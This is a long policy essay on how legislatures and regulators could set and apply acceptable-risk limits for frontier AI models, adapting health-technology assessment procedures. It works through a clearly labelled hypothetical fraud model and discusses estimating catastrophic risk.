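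The four conditions reached AI through a dispute over software that predicts crime. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, denied this. Both had evidence, because they were measuring fairness differently. An invented example with 100 people in each of two groups shows how this can happen:

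| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Do not reoffend but were rated high risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

In both groups, 60% of people with a high rating reoffend, as do 20% of people with a low one, so a rating means the same thing in each group. This was fairness by Northpointe's measure. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in the other group to have had a high rating, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to. Researchers have proved that when the groups reoffend at different rates, no algorithm can satisfy both measures, except in unrealistic cases such as perfect prediction.

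Pak-Hang Wong concludes in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that choosing between measures of fairness is a political decision that better engineering cannot settle, because each measure serves some people's interests at the expense of others'. Adjusting a program to treat defendants more equally can also make it less accurate, so courts may release more people who go on to commit violent crimes. Wong sees a similar problem in health care, where reasonable people disagree and nobody can satisfy every claim, but someone still has to decide.

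He therefore applies the four conditions to algorithms, with some changes. Under publicity, a company would have to explain in plain language who is likely to gain or lose from its choice, or the choice would be illegitimate. He replaces relevance with Badano's full acceptability. Public agencies would enforce the conditions on private firms. He also rejects a simpler method in which researchers have a crowd vote on which facts about a person an algorithm may use. Voting adds up preferences, but voters don't have to give reasons or answer the people the decision would hurt. The same criticism applies to taking an AI risk threshold straight from an opinion poll.

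The first part of Wong's argument is hard to dispute, because the mathematics rules out a technical solution. His own solution is less complete, as he admits. Under full acceptability, a court must look for the person with the strongest complaint, but that could be someone jailed because of a wrong prediction or someone attacked by a released defendant. Wong also leaves open who should take part in the discussion and how. Still, his central point applies to risk thresholds, which better engineering cannot settle either.

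Heinrichs argues that the conditions themselves need amending. His best example comes from kidney transplants in the United States. The original policy was to get as many QALYs as possible from each donated organ, which meant giving kidneys to patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although the policy never mentioned race. Fair-minded people could have accepted every reason for the policy and still been appalled by the result.

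Heinrichs proposes that decision-makers measure how a rule affects different groups before they accept the reasons for it. Algorithms can help them do this. One American program chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs from their past ones. Researchers found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same past costs. The program allocated care unfairly, but analysing it revealed how unequal earlier care had been. Heinrichs accepts that measurements can be biased too, and that a difference between groups does not by itself show what justice requires.

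Heinrichs's amendment is an improvement, although Daniels could reply that the appeal condition already allows decisions to be revised in light of new evidence. That condition helps only if someone collects the evidence, and by then patients may have gone without kidneys for years. The amendment is harder to apply to catastrophic risk because transplant lists produce data every year, whereas a regulator could not wait for several AI catastrophes to find out who suffers most. The regulator could still use the method for more frequent harms, such as cyberattacks, and check whether a limit that looks acceptable on average leaves hospitals or poorer countries with most of the danger.

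### Testing a limit on AI risk

No public body has yet set a maximum acceptable risk for frontier AI. The comparison below is therefore between what the companies do now and what a regulator that worked like NICE or Britain's nuclear inspectors could do:

| Condition | A company's limit | A public body's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Company publishes capability thresholds and some reasoning, but no level of acceptable risk | Body could publish the level and its reasons |
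| Relevance | Company may take competitors' behaviour into account | Body could disregard lost profits and judge all companies together |
| Appeal | Checks are mostly internal, such as a board that can reverse a decision | Body could hear challenges from companies and the public |
| Enforcement | Company mostly polices itself, with some legal checks | Courts and the legislature could hold the body to its rules |

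Publicity should let outsiders see whether a decision-maker is consistent. They cannot check this for OpenAI, because its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A public body could state a figure, though it would still have to keep some evidence secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would also help someone make one. Publishing the limit and the reasons for it would not help an attacker. NICE already does something similar, with a public threshold and secret prices.

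Relevance is harder to judge because companies can appeal to commercial rivalry in two ways. A company might argue that a delay would lose it customers, but that gives no one else a reason to accept a higher chance of being killed. It might also argue, as Anthropic does, that holding back would leave the lead to less careful companies. A fair-minded person could accept this second argument as relevant because it concerns public safety. It may still be false, though, and the company making it stands to profit if people believe it.

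Koessler and colleagues expect companies to consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. They also warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose the limit on added risk is a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and five companies are about to release similar models. The first model released would add a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the other four would add nothing more, because attackers could already get the same help from the first. If each company assumes that the other four will go ahead, it concludes that its own model adds no risk, and all five models pass. The public then faces ten times the permitted risk. A regulator with authority over all five companies could count the risk once and hold all the models back. A company's claim that its competitors will release similar models anyway should therefore count only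 if someone with no stake in the release has tested it.

Public bodies can use doubtful reasons too. NICE has let its committees give credit for "innovation" without clearly defining it. *Innovation as a value in healthcare priority-setting* found that committees interpreted the idea in different ways, so patients who lost out could not follow why some drugs got special consideration. According to *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, political and economic priorities seem to partly motivate NICE's interest in innovation. An AI regulator told to promote competitiveness would probably have the same problem.

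Badano's stricter condition would not settle the matter, because reasonable people disagree about which claims to compare. If everyone in a world of 8 billion people faces a 1 in a million risk of death from AI, each person's risk is tiny, and a cure for a common disease would easily outweigh it. But about 8,000 people would be expected to die, and if the regulator compares the cure with what one of them loses, that loss could outweigh the cure.

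The companies meet half of the condition on appeal. They revise their policies often, but each company decides when and in which direction, and outsiders who think the limit is too loose have no equivalent of NICE's appeal panel. Even a panel like NICE's would not hear objections to the limit itself, so people who think it is wrong would need a separate way to contest it. People at risk would also need help to appeal, because each may face too small a danger to make the effort worthwhile, whereas a company whose model the regulator has blocked has a strong incentive to appeal and can afford lawyers.

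The version of the enforcement condition that Heinrichs quotes allows voluntary regulation, which a company could claim to provide for itself. A later version, which Daniels published in 2010 and Wong adopts, requires public regulation. The later version suits AI better, because most of the people at risk are not the company's customers and cannot punish it by going elsewhere. Existing law meets some of this requirement through the European Commission's powers and California's fines, although a developer in California can still write itself a weaker framework. The disappearance of NICE's passages on compliance suggests that a public body needs an enforcer too.

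### Are regulators the most legitimate choice?

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to define risk thresholds, and better incentives, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that builds a dangerous model gets the revenue but bears only a small part of the risk. Once it has seen a risk estimate, it also has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable, which it can't do if someone else has set the limit in advance.

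The company may then be tempted to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the estimate into parts. One assessor could judge how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, another how much it helps them obtain the materials, and others the later steps. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a convenient figure. Regulators might also have to produce their own estimates, which would take considerable expertise.

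The four conditions mostly support the preference for regulators. A public body can disregard profits, consider all the companies at once and hear appeals from people who do not work for them, but being public does not guarantee that it will. Koessler and colleagues' own review of other industries gives some reason for doubt. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual. Few seem to have compared costs and benefits systematically. Copying is a reasonable way to begin, but the fact that railways use a figure would not satisfy someone who asked why AI should be allowed to impose the same risk.

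Hutton Ferris and Kniess think that parliaments should decide the biggest questions of health policy and officials the smallest, with citizens' assemblies perhaps useful for some in between. How much risk of catastrophe a country should accept is one of the biggest policy questions. By that reasoning, an elected legislature should set the level, or at least approve it, and the regulator should work out what it means for particular models. Legislatures are slow, and few of their members know much about AI, so in practice the regulator would probably propose the figure. It could consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s.

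Koessler and colleagues would still prefer thresholds set by companies to none. A company's threshold would lack the authority of a regulator's, but critics would have a specific figure to dispute, and the company would have to explain why it had not chosen a lower one.

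## How would the health procedure run for a frontier AI model?

A legislature would need a way to estimate AI risk before it could set a limit on it, and the people making the estimate should have no say over the limit. Otherwise someone who wants a model released can bias the estimate, and outsiders can't tell whether a dispute is about the facts or about how much danger to accept. NICE only partly separates these tasks, since the committee that refused Enhertu both chose the survival curve and judged the result. The European Union separates them more clearly, because its member states now assess new medicines jointly, but each decides which ones to pay for.

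### Shared evidence, separate decisions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) introduced joint clinical assessments. Since 12 January 2025 they have covered new cancer medicines and gene and cell therapies. Medicines for rare diseases follow in 2028, and other medicines with EU-wide licences in 2030.

A joint report describes how a medicine's effects compare with those of other treatments, and how certain the evidence is. It may not contain "any value judgement", rank one health outcome above another or conclude that the medicine is worth having. It can state that a medicine delays a cancer by three months and causes more nausea, but not that the delay is worth the nausea. This restriction exists because the EU's treaties leave health budgets to the member states.

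Each country first lists the patients, treatment, comparators and outcomes it needs the assessment to cover. Officials merge the lists into a single scope, as pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice* explains. If two countries treat a disease with different drugs, the report can compare the new medicine with both. The company then submits one file of evidence, and no country may demand the same data again.

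An assessor from one country and a co-assessor from another write the draft. They may not have financial interests in the industry that could affect their impartiality. Patients and doctors can comment on the draft, but the company may only correct factual errors and mark commercial secrets. If the member states cannot agree on the science, the report includes the dissenting opinions and the reasons for them. The European Commission checks that everyone followed the procedure but has no vote on the content.

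Each country must give the report "due consideration" and later tell the others how it used the report, but no country has to accept the findings. The European Parliament wanted a stronger duty but had to compromise, according to its *Health technology assessment (HTA)*.

### The first joint assessments

HTA bodies in Ireland and Germany wrote the first report, which covered tovorafenib, a drug for children with a type of slow-growing brain tumour. The member states endorsed it on 30 April 2026, and the Commission published it on 9 June, according to the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026). By the end of June, countries had begun 18 assessments, of which 14 were still under way and three had stopped early, according to Commission official Valentina Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026). Redacción Médica's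 *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026) put the number of published reports at six on 1 December.

Six reports in almost two years is a slow start, though not necessarily a sign of failure. The rules apply only to medicines whose makers applied for a licence after January 2025, and a report is not due until 30 days after the licence is granted.

The German co-assessor's head of drug assessment said the tovorafenib assessment showed that the new process works (IQWiG, 2026). It does show that member states can endorse a common description of the evidence, but there is much less evidence that the process saves effort. In July, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, only Germany had begun a national assessment of the drug. Germany published its own benefit assessment in August (G-BA, *Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln mit neuen Wirkstoffen nach § 35a SGB V*, 2026). Croatia's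 public health institute, by contrast, issued a translation of the joint summary (HZJZ, *Prijevod sažetka izvješća o Zajedničkoj kliničkoj procjeni zemalja članica Europske unije*, 2026).

Germany also shows why countries wanted to keep the value judgements for themselves. Under German law, a licensed drug for a rare disease automatically counts as better than existing treatment until its sales to the public insurers pass €30 million. Until then, the Federal Joint Committee decides only how much better it is, according to G-BA's *Tagesordnung 59. Sitzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026), the agenda for a December meeting. Another country might reasonably think this too generous, but both can use the same joint report because it contains no judgement on the rule.

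### A joint assessment of an AI model

The rest of this section tests the health procedure by applying it to a hypothetical frontier AI model. The new model would increase fraud by helping criminals write convincing messages and imitate voices. No government uses the procedure for AI models, and all the figures for this model are invented.

Several governments could assess such a model together, as the member states do with medicines. Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and one shared file would spare the company from answering the same questions in every country. The four parts of a medicine's scope translate fairly directly:

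| Part of the scope | Medicine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Patients who might take it | Anyone whom criminals might defraud, including people who never use the model |
| What the assessors examine | The medicine as licensed | The model with its planned safeguards and terms of access |
| Comparison | Treatments in current use | Models already on sale, or a world without AI |
| Outcomes | Survival, symptoms, side effects | Money lost to fraud, gains to users |

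The European practice of answering every country's question would help with the dispute over baselines. Suppose the model would add £200 million a year to fraud losses compared with the models already on sale, and £350 million compared with a world without AI. The assessors would report both figures. Each country would state in advance which baseline it uses, so a company could not pick the more flattering one afterwards.

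The health procedure seems to need two changes for frontier AI. First, an incomplete file should block a model's release. European officials ask a company once more for missing evidence and then abandon the assessment. If an AI company could still release its model after that, it might benefit from withholding the evidence. Second, the assessors would have to work without a clinical trial. They would combine the company's tests and records of misuse with what governments and banks know about fraudsters, which would produce a wide range of estimates.

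### What counts as harm

The authority setting the limit must first decide which risks it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on a narrow set of risks should be stricter than a limit on a broad one, because the narrow set is a smaller part of the total. American regulators of rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old total. An AI regulator that set separate limits for fraud, blackmail and data theft would need to check their total.

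The period a limit covers also matters. One year would suit a company's business year and is long enough to observe fraud, but it could be too short to cover a biological weapon, which a terrorist group might need several years to build with a model's help. American nuclear regulators also define limits by place, counting the people within 1 mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another. Distance would not work for AI, because a criminal can use a model against victims anywhere.

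Someone also has to decide how directly the model must cause a harm for it to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest first asking, as lawyers do, whether the harm would have happened without the model, and then perhaps counting only direct effects. That rule would include money that a fraudster steals with the model's help but not the wages lost by a worker whom the model replaces. It makes the estimate manageable, but it is also a value judgement to which the displaced worker may well object, so the authority should make the choice openly and not leave it to the assessors.

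In the example, the limit covers the extra money that people in one country lose to fraud in a year because of the model. The joint assessment estimates this loss at £200 million, with a range of £50 million to £800 million. It also estimates that the model would benefit its users by £1 billion a year.

### What the panel would decide

A citizens' panel would then advise on how much different people's losses should count. In this case, none of the victims use the model. They get none of its benefits and never agreed to the risk, so the panel advises counting their losses double.

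The organisers could borrow the threshold technique from patient surveys to get a more specific answer than the "higher" or "lower" of NICE's dialogue. Members would only have to say whether it is better to prevent £100 million of losses to users or £80 million of losses to non-users. If most chose the non-users, the organisers would lower the £80 million figure and ask again. If members were evenly split when it reached £50 million, the weight on losses to non-users would be two.

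The panel would receive the joint assessment, including any dissenting opinions, and discuss only whose losses matter more. It would not estimate the size of the danger, because newcomers' estimates can depend on who briefs them, as the Harvard event suggested. The briefing could still be slanted, for instance by introducing members to a pensioner who lost her savings but not to a small business that the model rescued. The organisers should therefore let supporters and critics of the release see the material beforehand.

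### Three trade-offs in the limit

The legislature sets the limit or approves one that a regulator proposes. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that must be made in setting it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of reducing risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

Suppose the legislature ties the limit to benefits, so that weighted losses to non-users should not exceed half of what users gain. For a model worth £1 billion a year to its users, the limit would be £500 million a year. International shipping regulators did something similar when they worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks and applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by companies' revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more than the fee for using the model that helped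 to make it.

Unlike a fixed sum, a ratio would not allow a trivial product to do as much harm as a valuable one. If the model were worth only £100 million a year, the limit would be half of that, £50 million, and the model would fail by a wide margin. But a ratio also gives the company a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so the assessors would have to check those as carefully as the harms.

Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always be considered when setting a limit, even if the people who apply it should then ignore those benefits. In the example, the committee could not exceed the £500 million limit on the grounds that a model was popular or its maker was important to the economy. This makes the limit stricter than NICE's threshold, which committees can exceed.

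The legislature could copy British nuclear law and require safeguards even when the risk is below the limit, unless the money, effort and time they require are grossly disproportionate to the harm they prevent. The company would then have to run identity checks that cost £30 million a year and prevent £60 million of fraud, but would not have to review every conversation by hand, which would cost £900 million and prevent another £10 million. The £200 million estimate assumes that the company has already taken the compulsory measures.

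Delay is harder to judge. Suppose the company could build a filter that halves the remaining fraud, but this would take three months, during which users would lose £250 million of benefits. On the central estimate, the filter would prevent £100 million of fraud a year, or £200 million after doubling, so it would take 15 months to make up for the delay. On the upper estimate, it would take less than four months. Companies now replace their best models so often that this one might be obsolete within 15 months. Whether to wait therefore depends on which estimate is right, unless the company can reuse the filter in its next model.

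When risk is uncertain, reducing the chance of releasing an unsafe model raises the chance of blocking one that would have been safe enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe and harder to reverse. Some regulators build extra caution into the limit itself. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Fraud calls for less caution because a bank can refund a victim.

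The legislature might therefore require the committee to refuse the model if the central estimate is above the limit, and allow it to release the model without conditions if the upper estimate is below the limit. If the limit lies between the two estimates, the committee could release the model only on conditions that would stop the losses in time.

### Applying the limit

A standing committee, whose members have no financial ties to AI companies, applies the limit to the model:

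| Estimate | Added fraud per year | After doubling | Limit of £500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | £50 million | £100 million | Passes |
| Central | £200 million | £400 million | Passes |
| Upper | £800 million | £1.6 billion | Fails |

The doubling lowers the limit to £250 million of actual losses without changing what anyone loses. The committee should publish the figures with and without the doubling, as NICE's analysts do with the severity weight, so that everyone can see this.

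The central estimate passes, but the average may not. If the lower and upper figures each have a one in four chance of being right and the central figure has a one in two chance, the average loss is £312.5 million, or £625 million after doubling, which is above the limit. A committee would release the model if it looked only at the central estimate and refuse it if it looked only at the average, so the rule has to specify in advance which figure counts.

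Under the rule in the example, the committee can choose between refusing the model and releasing it on conditions. The obvious condition is a review after three months, at which the company must withdraw the model if fraud is running at the upper estimate. The next table gives the benefits to users minus the doubled losses in the first year:

| Added fraud per year | Chance | Refuse | Release for the whole year | Release, but withdraw after three months if fraud is at the upper estimate |
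|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 25% | 0 | +£900 million | +£900 million |
| £200 million | 50% | 0 | +£600 million | +£600 million |
| £800 million | 25% | 0 | −£600 million | −£150 million |
| Average | | 0 | +£375 million | +£488 million |

Releasing the model on this condition gives the best average result. It keeps all the benefits if fraud is low or moderate, and cuts the loss by three-quarters if fraud is high. It also stays within the limit, since three months at the upper rate would cost £200 million, or £400 million after doubling. Refusing the model for a year would avoid that loss, but the committee might know little more afterwards, because it is hard to learn how criminals will use a model until they have it.

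Medicine has its own versions of this, such as managed access in the NHS. Tovorafenib has a conditional licence, according to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* (2026), which means European regulators allowed its sale on less complete evidence than usual and expect the company to provide more.

### Monitoring, appeal and review

At the upper rate, fraud would use up the £250 million allowance in less than four months, so a review after six months would come too late. A review after three months might be soon enough, depending on how quickly banks can collect the figures. Suppose fraud losses normally vary by about £40 million from one quarter to the next. The central estimate of £50 million in added losses a quarter could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the upper estimate of £200 million could not. Monitoring would therefore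 detect losses at the upper rate, which the committee most needs to catch, although it might take a year or more to tell whether losses were slightly above or below the limit.

Investigators would also need to examine a sample of frauds for signs of the model's use, because total losses would not show what had caused a rise. The company would have to hand over its records of misuse, but it should not be the only source, because it would lose the product if the figures were bad.

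If victims take two months to notice and report a fraud, the first review would have only about one month of complete data. In that case the committee could limit the release to a quarter of the planned customers. If fraud fell in proportion, even the upper estimate would be £200 million a year, or £400 million after doubling, and the model could stay on sale all year without breaching the limit. The smaller release would lose up to £750 million in benefits. But fraudsters might be keener than other customers to get early access, so fraud might fall by much less than three-quarters. The company would therefore have to choose the first customers carefully, for instance by starting with hospitals and universities.

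The company could appeal against the committee's decision, and so could a consumer body publicly funded to represent potential victims. Either could argue that the committee had acted unfairly or misread the evidence. Anyone who objected to the panel's weight or the limit itself could challenge it when the legislature reviews them. Each month of delay deprives users of benefits worth about £83 million, so appeals would need a short deadline.

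The joint assessment would need updating as well. European countries update a report if they stated in it that more evidence was needed, or if a member state asks and new evidence is available. They also reassess a medicine when a company wants to sell it for a new purpose. For AI, the equivalent would be a new version of the model, or permission for it to use tools such as a telephone line or a bank account. Either could increase fraud so much that the old estimate would no longer be useful.

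### What would reverse the decision

If monitoring narrowed the range of estimated losses so that even the upper estimate was below £250 million a year, the committee could remove the conditions on the release. If losses were clearly running above that, the company would have to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

A different value judgement could also reverse the decision on the same evidence. The central estimate reaches the limit at a panel weight of 2.5, so the committee would have to refuse the model at a weight of three. If the panel had given non-users no extra weight, the central estimate would have been well below the limit, but the upper estimate of £800 million would still have exceeded it. The conditions on the release therefore do not depend on the doubling, although the time before the first review does.

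The decision depends most on whether the company can withdraw the model. It can if customers use the model through the company's own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download, because criminals could keep their copies. Even a conditional release would then be permanent, and the rule would require the committee to refuse. The committee would also have to refuse if the model could cause catastrophic harm, because monitoring might reveal the harm only after it was too late to prevent it.

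On average, an unrestricted release of the downloadable model still produces a net benefit of £375 million in the first year, even with the victims' losses counted double, so someone who cares only about the total would think it wrong to refuse it. The legislature in the example set a limit because the gains go to the model's users while other people bear the losses, and a net benefit does not by itself compensate them. If the company had to repay every victim in full, much of the reason for the limit would disappear, and the committee could reasonably ask the legislature for a higher one.

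## Where does the health procedure fail for frontier AI?

The health procedure could handle the fraud model because the highest estimate of losses was only 16 times the lowest, banks could refund the victims, and the company could withdraw the model if losses were too high. None of these conditions holds for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. A pandemic would also kill people outside the country whose legislature had set the limit.

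### Estimates too wide for a limit

Suppose a model could contribute to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and experts put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million a year. Expected deaths then range from 1,000 a year to 0.1. If the legislature has set a limit of 10 expected deaths a year, the model's risk could be anywhere from 100 times the limit to one hundredth of it.

The committee could combine the estimates into a single figure, but the result would depend on the method:

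| Method | Annual probability | Expected deaths | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | Passes |
| Midpoint, counting in factors of ten | 1 in 1 million | 10 | Exactly at the limit |
| Average, if each factor of ten is equally likely | About 1 in 92,000 | 109 | Fails |
| Average of the lowest and highest | About 1 in 20,000 | 500 | Fails |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Fails |

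An analyst could defend any of the three middle rows, though their values differ fiftyfold on the same evidence. Halving the highest estimate would nearly halve both averages, so in practice the decision would depend on the highest figure that a credible expert was willing to give.

A year without a catastrophe would barely narrow the range, because even at the highest estimate a catastrophe would occur in only 1 year in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1 in a million, the committee would need about 3 million years without a catastrophe.

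Medicines regulators know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so they mainly need to find out how often a new drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count side effects. But nobody can yet list the harms from frontier AI, and analysts cannot give a probability to an event they have not thought of.

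Recent work on risk modelling tries to fill this gap. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as laying out the steps on each path from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe that path is. They find that most published work on AI does only one of these. Developers mainly test capabilities, which are only one input to estimates of likelihood and severity.

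Published estimates also tend to neglect how success at one step of an attack can make success at the others more likely. If an attack has three independent steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, the whole attack has a 1 in a million chance. If one AI model helps with all three, so that an attacker who manages the first step has an even chance at each of the others, the chance rises to 1 in 400, which is 2,500 times higher.

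Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power station from the known failure rates of its parts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this method does not work for AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into such parts and because an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, and to write down their assumptions. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a precise figure, but the estimates in the example would still cover four bands.

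Asking experts directly about AI risk produces alarming answers that are hard to use. In a survey of 272 experts reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, respondents gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. With cost-effective precautions, they still put all 24 above 5%. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A committee could not convert these answers into expected deaths, because $100 billion in damage is a far lower bar than a million deaths.

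The answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not have believed the total was that high, but a committee has no simple way to work it out from the survey.

A wide range of estimates does not always prevent a decision, as SaBTO's choice about British plasma showed. The legislature could tell the committee to use the highest estimate, in which case the model in the example would fail. The company would then have to show that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in a million. Since nobody knows how to show this for a general-purpose model, the rule would in effect ban any model that experts could plausibly connect to a catastrophe. A ban may be right, but legislators should know before they vote that the rule would have this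 effect.

Fixed requirements are probably a better response. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. An AI regulator could adapt the American aircraft rule on single failures and require AI systems to withhold instructions for a biological weapon even if any one safeguard fails. Testers could look for violations without knowing how many terrorists there are. But they could not prove that there were none, because developers do not understand in detail how their models work. This is why Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that developers can prove safe.

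### Forcing insurers to estimate

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that governments improve the estimates by copying an American exercise in terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

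Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. Estimated losses from one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and his co-authors note that people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, and that the United States now has a thriving market for terrorism insurance. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency.

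Their proposal seems well worth its price, but it addresses the size of the harm, and in the example the larger uncertainty is about its probability. The Treasury asks insurers how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. A similar exercise for AI might show that a particular pandemic would kill 30 million people rather than 10 million, which would triple the expected deaths, but estimates of its probability would still vary by a factor of 10,000.

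*Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters also estimate probabilities. One team would write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would judge them, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is. This would probably work best for events that resemble past ones, such as a cloud computing failure. Underwriters are good at pricing risks because they have claims to learn from and lose money when they are wrong. With an unprecedented pandemic, they would have no such claims and would not lose money for being wrong.

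Insurers are wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance against lawsuits as it might need. Private insurers could not cover the worst cases. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge AI developers according to their risk, but concedes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

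### Losses that do not average out

NICE can reasonably judge drugs by their average results because it appraises dozens a year. If it overestimates one drug, it may underestimate another, and after a bad decision the NHS still has next year's budget. No later decision could make up for an extinction caused by frontier AI.

Suppose a society can repeat a gamble that has a 99% chance of making it 20% richer and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each round increases average wealth by about 19% (0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188), so someone who looks only at the average would always play again. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 30 million times its starting level, but there is a 63% chance that the society has been destroyed. After 300 rounds that chance is 95%, and the average has kept rising because the society is so rich in the few cases where it survives.

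An economist could reply that the gamble only shows that wealth is the wrong thing to average. A person who is already rich gains little from becoming 20% richer but loses everything by dying. Once the calculation accounts for this, stopping eventually becomes the better choice. Charles Jones of Stanford University worked out when to stop in *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In his simplest model, AI increases consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop using it. The answer depends on the value of a year of life compared with a year's consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States today. It is worth continuing as long as

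growth rate > annual risk × value of life

At the start, the value of life is 6, and 10% is greater than 1% × 6 = 6%, so society uses AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of life rises. When it reaches 10, 1% × 10 equals 10%, and society should stop using AI.

How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists represent it with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. The results are very different:

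| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The technology and the danger are the same in all three rows, but the acceptable chance of extinction varies from one in three to about one in 40. If the annual risk were 2%, society should never start, whatever the curvature, because 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than the growth rate.

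Jones also considers an AI that makes people live longer. The acceptable risk can then rise to roughly one in four even when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Many people would reject that risk, including the half of respondents to Australia's SARA survey who refused even a 1% risk.

This reply shows that part of the health procedure still works, because benefits and harms can be compared even when a loss is permanent. A citizens' panel could discuss curvature (γ) much as NICE's participants discussed severity. The organisers could ask, for example, whether doubling a rich person's income does as much good as doubling a poor person's. But NICE's participants argued over weights between 1 and 1.7, whereas a modest disagreement over γ changes the acceptable risk more than tenfold. Jones's simplest model also leaves out the people who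 would never be born if humanity went extinct, and counting them would make the estimated loss much larger.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley show that governments should take precautions even if they leave future generations out. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for roads and pollution. They suggest a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect it to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe in that period by at least 0.1 percentage points. With about 330 million Americans, that would save 330,000 of them on average, at a cost of

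$400 billion ÷ 330,000 ≈ $1.2 million per life

American agencies commonly spend up to about $10 million to save a life, so the measures would still pass if they reduced the risk by only an eighth as much as Shulman and Thornley expect. But if the reduction were 100 times smaller than they expect, each life saved would cost about $120 million, and an error of that size is quite possible when experts disagree by a factor of 10,000. Their argument strongly supports buying safeguards, but it is less useful to a committee deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough.

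### The missing budget

The cost-effectiveness threshold has a factual basis because the NHS has a limited budget, so paying for a new drug displaces other care. AI regulators have no equivalent budget of acceptable risk. A regulator that approves one dangerous AI model does not have to refuse another, so it could approve 50 models that each look tolerable without noticing their combined risk.

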